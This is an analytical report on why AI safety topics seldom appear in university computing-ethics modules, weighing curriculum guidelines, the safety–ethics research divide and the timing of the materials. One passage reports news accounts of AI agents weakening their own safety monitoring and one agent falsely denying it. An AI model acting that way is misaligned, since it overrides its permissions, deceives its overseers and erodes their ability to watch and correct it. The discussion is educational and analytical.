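The main guidelines are *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), a joint project of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its AI chapter, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), recommends 12 hours of AI for every computer science student, three of them on applications and social impact. The social impact topics are ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human autonomy and oversight,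 regulation, and sustainability. The chapter doesn't mention AI alignment, reward hacking or catastrophic risk.

Some topics in the guidelines are related to the safety topics. Under the guidelines, every student should learn how to deal with "underspecified or ill-posed problems", which overlaps with the broad definition of goal specification. The optional material on robotics includes autonomous weapons and "human oversight and control". A department could teach loss of control under either heading, but it could also follow the guidelines fully without teaching it.

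ACM's *SEP CS Core* lists the required topics on society and ethics, beginning with the social implications of computing at a time when AI's capabilities are "rapidly evolving". The word "safety" appears only in connection with liability for software, and the list doesn't include loss of control or catastrophic AI risk.

The committee doesn't seem to have rejected these topics. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) lists the major comments on a draft of the AI chapter that the committee sent to AI researchers and educators in October 2023. In ten of the 14 entries, commenters asked for more attention to ethics or related issues such as privacy. The committee responded by raising the time for applications and social impact from two hours to three, partly to cover generative models as well. None of the entries records a request for AI safety or alignment. When asked to add a separate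 unit on AI ethics to an earlier draft, the committee had declined because it wanted instructors to cover ethics throughout the curriculum, according to ACM's *AI Beta Revision Report* (2023).

Newer recommendations have the same gap. The Computing Research Association's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026), based on workshops with 29 participants from 29 institutions, lists eight foundational areas for an AI program. The ethics area consists of human-computer interaction, fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The list includes agentic AI, under applications and systems, but not AI safety or alignment. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), which covers accreditation rules for computing degrees, includes security, privacy, the responsible use of AI, and the effects of computing on society.

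The omission is well documented, but there is little documentation of whether it influenced the modules. The CS2023 committee was still revising its draft in the semester of Harvard's last public modules, so the final version can't have shaped them. The final version also names autonomous weapons and human oversight, which few modules cover. The guidelines and the modules probably resemble each other because the people who wrote them shared an idea of what AI ethics includes.

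### Separate research communities

That shared idea may come from a division between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two groups of researchers who both want AI to serve human values. Safety researchers work on problems such as very capable systems, deception and existential risk, while ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and harms that are already happening. If module authors come mainly from the ethics side, even modules in AI courses will tend to be about fairness. This would explain the 13 Stanford entries that fit alone does not explain.

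Roytburg and Miller measured the division between safety and ethics research using papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They searched 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. Of these, 44.6% contained only safety keywords, 45.9% contained only ethics keywords, and 9.5% contained both.

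They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The share was 73.5% for safety authors' links and 68.2% for ethics authors' links.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because each cross-field link counts against both groups but only once in the total. For example, if there are 100 links between safety authors, 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the two groups, safety authors have 136 links, of which 100 (about 74%) stay in their field. Ethics authors have 113, of which 77 (68%) do. Overall, 177 of the 213 links (83%) stay within a field. If these authors had chosen partners at random, about half of the links would have done so.

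The three percentages match so closely that the calculation appears to leave out the 2,328 authors (51% of the network) who had worked on both subjects. The 83.1% figure is therefore good evidence that specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, but it makes the research community as a whole look more divided than it is.

The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration would exist without any division. A clearer sign of division is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

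The study covers conference papers, not teaching, and many module authors are philosophers who may not publish at these conferences. Placing them on the ethics side is an inference, which anyone could check by looking up their publications.

Stanford's general AI course offers some indirect evidence about why safety topics are rare. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Roytburg and Miller credit with defining the technical research agenda, lists five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and coping with conditions that differ from those in training. The course's ethics lectures and assignments have included the first four, so someone who prepared them probably knew the safety literature. Few other AI courses in the repositories show signs that anyone with that knowledge helped prepare them.

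### Whether catastrophic risk is too speculative

Some critics think that catastrophic AI risk deserves little attention, a view Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. These critics argue that concentrating on improbable disasters diverts limited talent, money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, many of whom belong to marginalized groups, and delays justice for them. In a classroom, an hour on human extinction could replace an hour on an algorithm that already helps officials decide which families to investigate.

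The safety topics may also be harder to teach through the real data, real scenarios and case studies that CS2023 recommends for machine learning ethics. Students can examine the records of a biased algorithm, but there is no AI catastrophe for them to examine, so they may end up speculating.

Defenders can reply that an unlikely risk can still matter a great deal. A 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad, in expected deaths, as 10,000 certain ones. Critics can answer that nobody knows whether the probability is 1% or one in a billion, and that with invented numbers any imagined disaster can outweigh any real harm. This is a good objection to precise estimates but a weaker reason to teach nothing, because not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is tiny, and how to act under such uncertainty is a suitable subject for an ethics class.

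The distraction argument also depends on how much attention would be diverted. It has some force when a foundation divides its whole budget, but one more module would be about 2% of a collection the size of Stanford's. The subjects also overlap. Roytburg and Miller, who don't take a side, point out that accountability in ethics research and scalable oversight in safety research both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems.

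It is unclear whether this argument influenced the modules, since no author gives it as a reason in the published comments. The pattern of coverage partly fits it. Goal specification has real cases and appears in a few modules, loss of control appears in one homework question, and catastrophic AI risk doesn't appear at all. But module authors often use imaginary cases, so being hypothetical doesn't disqualify a topic. Harvard's students have discussed a fictional contact tracing app and an invented ride-hailing app, and other students have decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

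Loss of control has also become less hypothetical. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Later that month, ABC News described two more cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

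Monitoring is one of the main ways people oversee an agent, so an agent that weakens it reduces human control, whatever the cause. OpenAI discovered what had happened and could still act, so it had not permanently lost control. AI agents that undermine oversight are no longer speculative, though a permanent loss of control and a catastrophe caused by AI still are, since neither has happened. A teacher can now find a real case on oversight much more easily than when most of the modules were written.

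### Date of writing

Embedded ethics began as a response to earlier problems. Dougherty traces it partly to well-known failures of algorithmic systems in the mid-2010s. Brown and colleagues connect the wider interest in computing ethics to the "techlash", public anger at technology companies over privacy violations, monopolies and business strategies. Given these origins, privacy and discrimination were natural first topics. Harvard's public entries stop in fall 2023, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

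If safety topics are rare mainly because most modules are older, newer materials should cover them more often. This is true at Stanford, where the lecture that mentions scalable oversight, the assignment on safe exploration and Hu's slides on value alignment all date from late 2025 or 2026. However, a few items from one university don't establish a general trend.

Timing does not fully explain why the safety topics are rare. Researchers had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the boat-race experiment by the end of 2016, just before Harvard's first modules, so teachers could have used reward hacking from the start. The two modules closest to loss of control are both fairly old. Harvard published its entry on autonomous weapons in 2020, and Carnegie Mellon's module on autonomous agents comes from a student project of about 2021. More recent lessons don't always move toward safety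 either, and Harvard's newer topics include deepfakes.

Part of the rarity may also come from gaps in the record, since some lectures on alignment never got a repository entry.

### Ranking the explanations

The factors below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each one makes safety topics rarer than other ethics topics. A factor can be a serious obstacle to teaching ethics and still rank low.

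| Rank | Explanation | What is documented | What remains inferred or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fit with the course | Module authors and instructors give it as a reason | Most modules in AI courses are about other topics |
| 2 | Date of writing | Harvard's public entries stop in 2023, and several of Stanford's safety materials date from 2025 or later | Reward hacking was rare in modules even though good examples existed by 2016 |
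| 3 | Separate research communities | Safety and ethics specialists seldom write papers together | Nobody has checked which field module authors come from |
| 4 | Student agency | Students resist problems they feel powerless to affect | Goal specification is rare even though students can control a reward function |
| 5 | Curriculum guidelines | CS2023 omits alignment and catastrophic AI risk | Most of the public modules are older than the guidelines |
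| 6 | Time and expertise | Instructors report both as barriers to teaching ethics | The same barriers apply to fairness and privacy |
| 7 | Too speculative | Critics make the argument about research priorities | No module author gives it as a reason, and many modules use imaginary cases |

Fit with the course material ranks first because it is the only explanation module authors have given for their choice of topic. It mainly explains why some courses have no safety topics at all. Within AI courses, the division between research communities is probably the better explanation, though the evidence for it is less direct. The technical material in those courses suits reward hacking as well as fairness, so the choice depends on which problems the author already knows.
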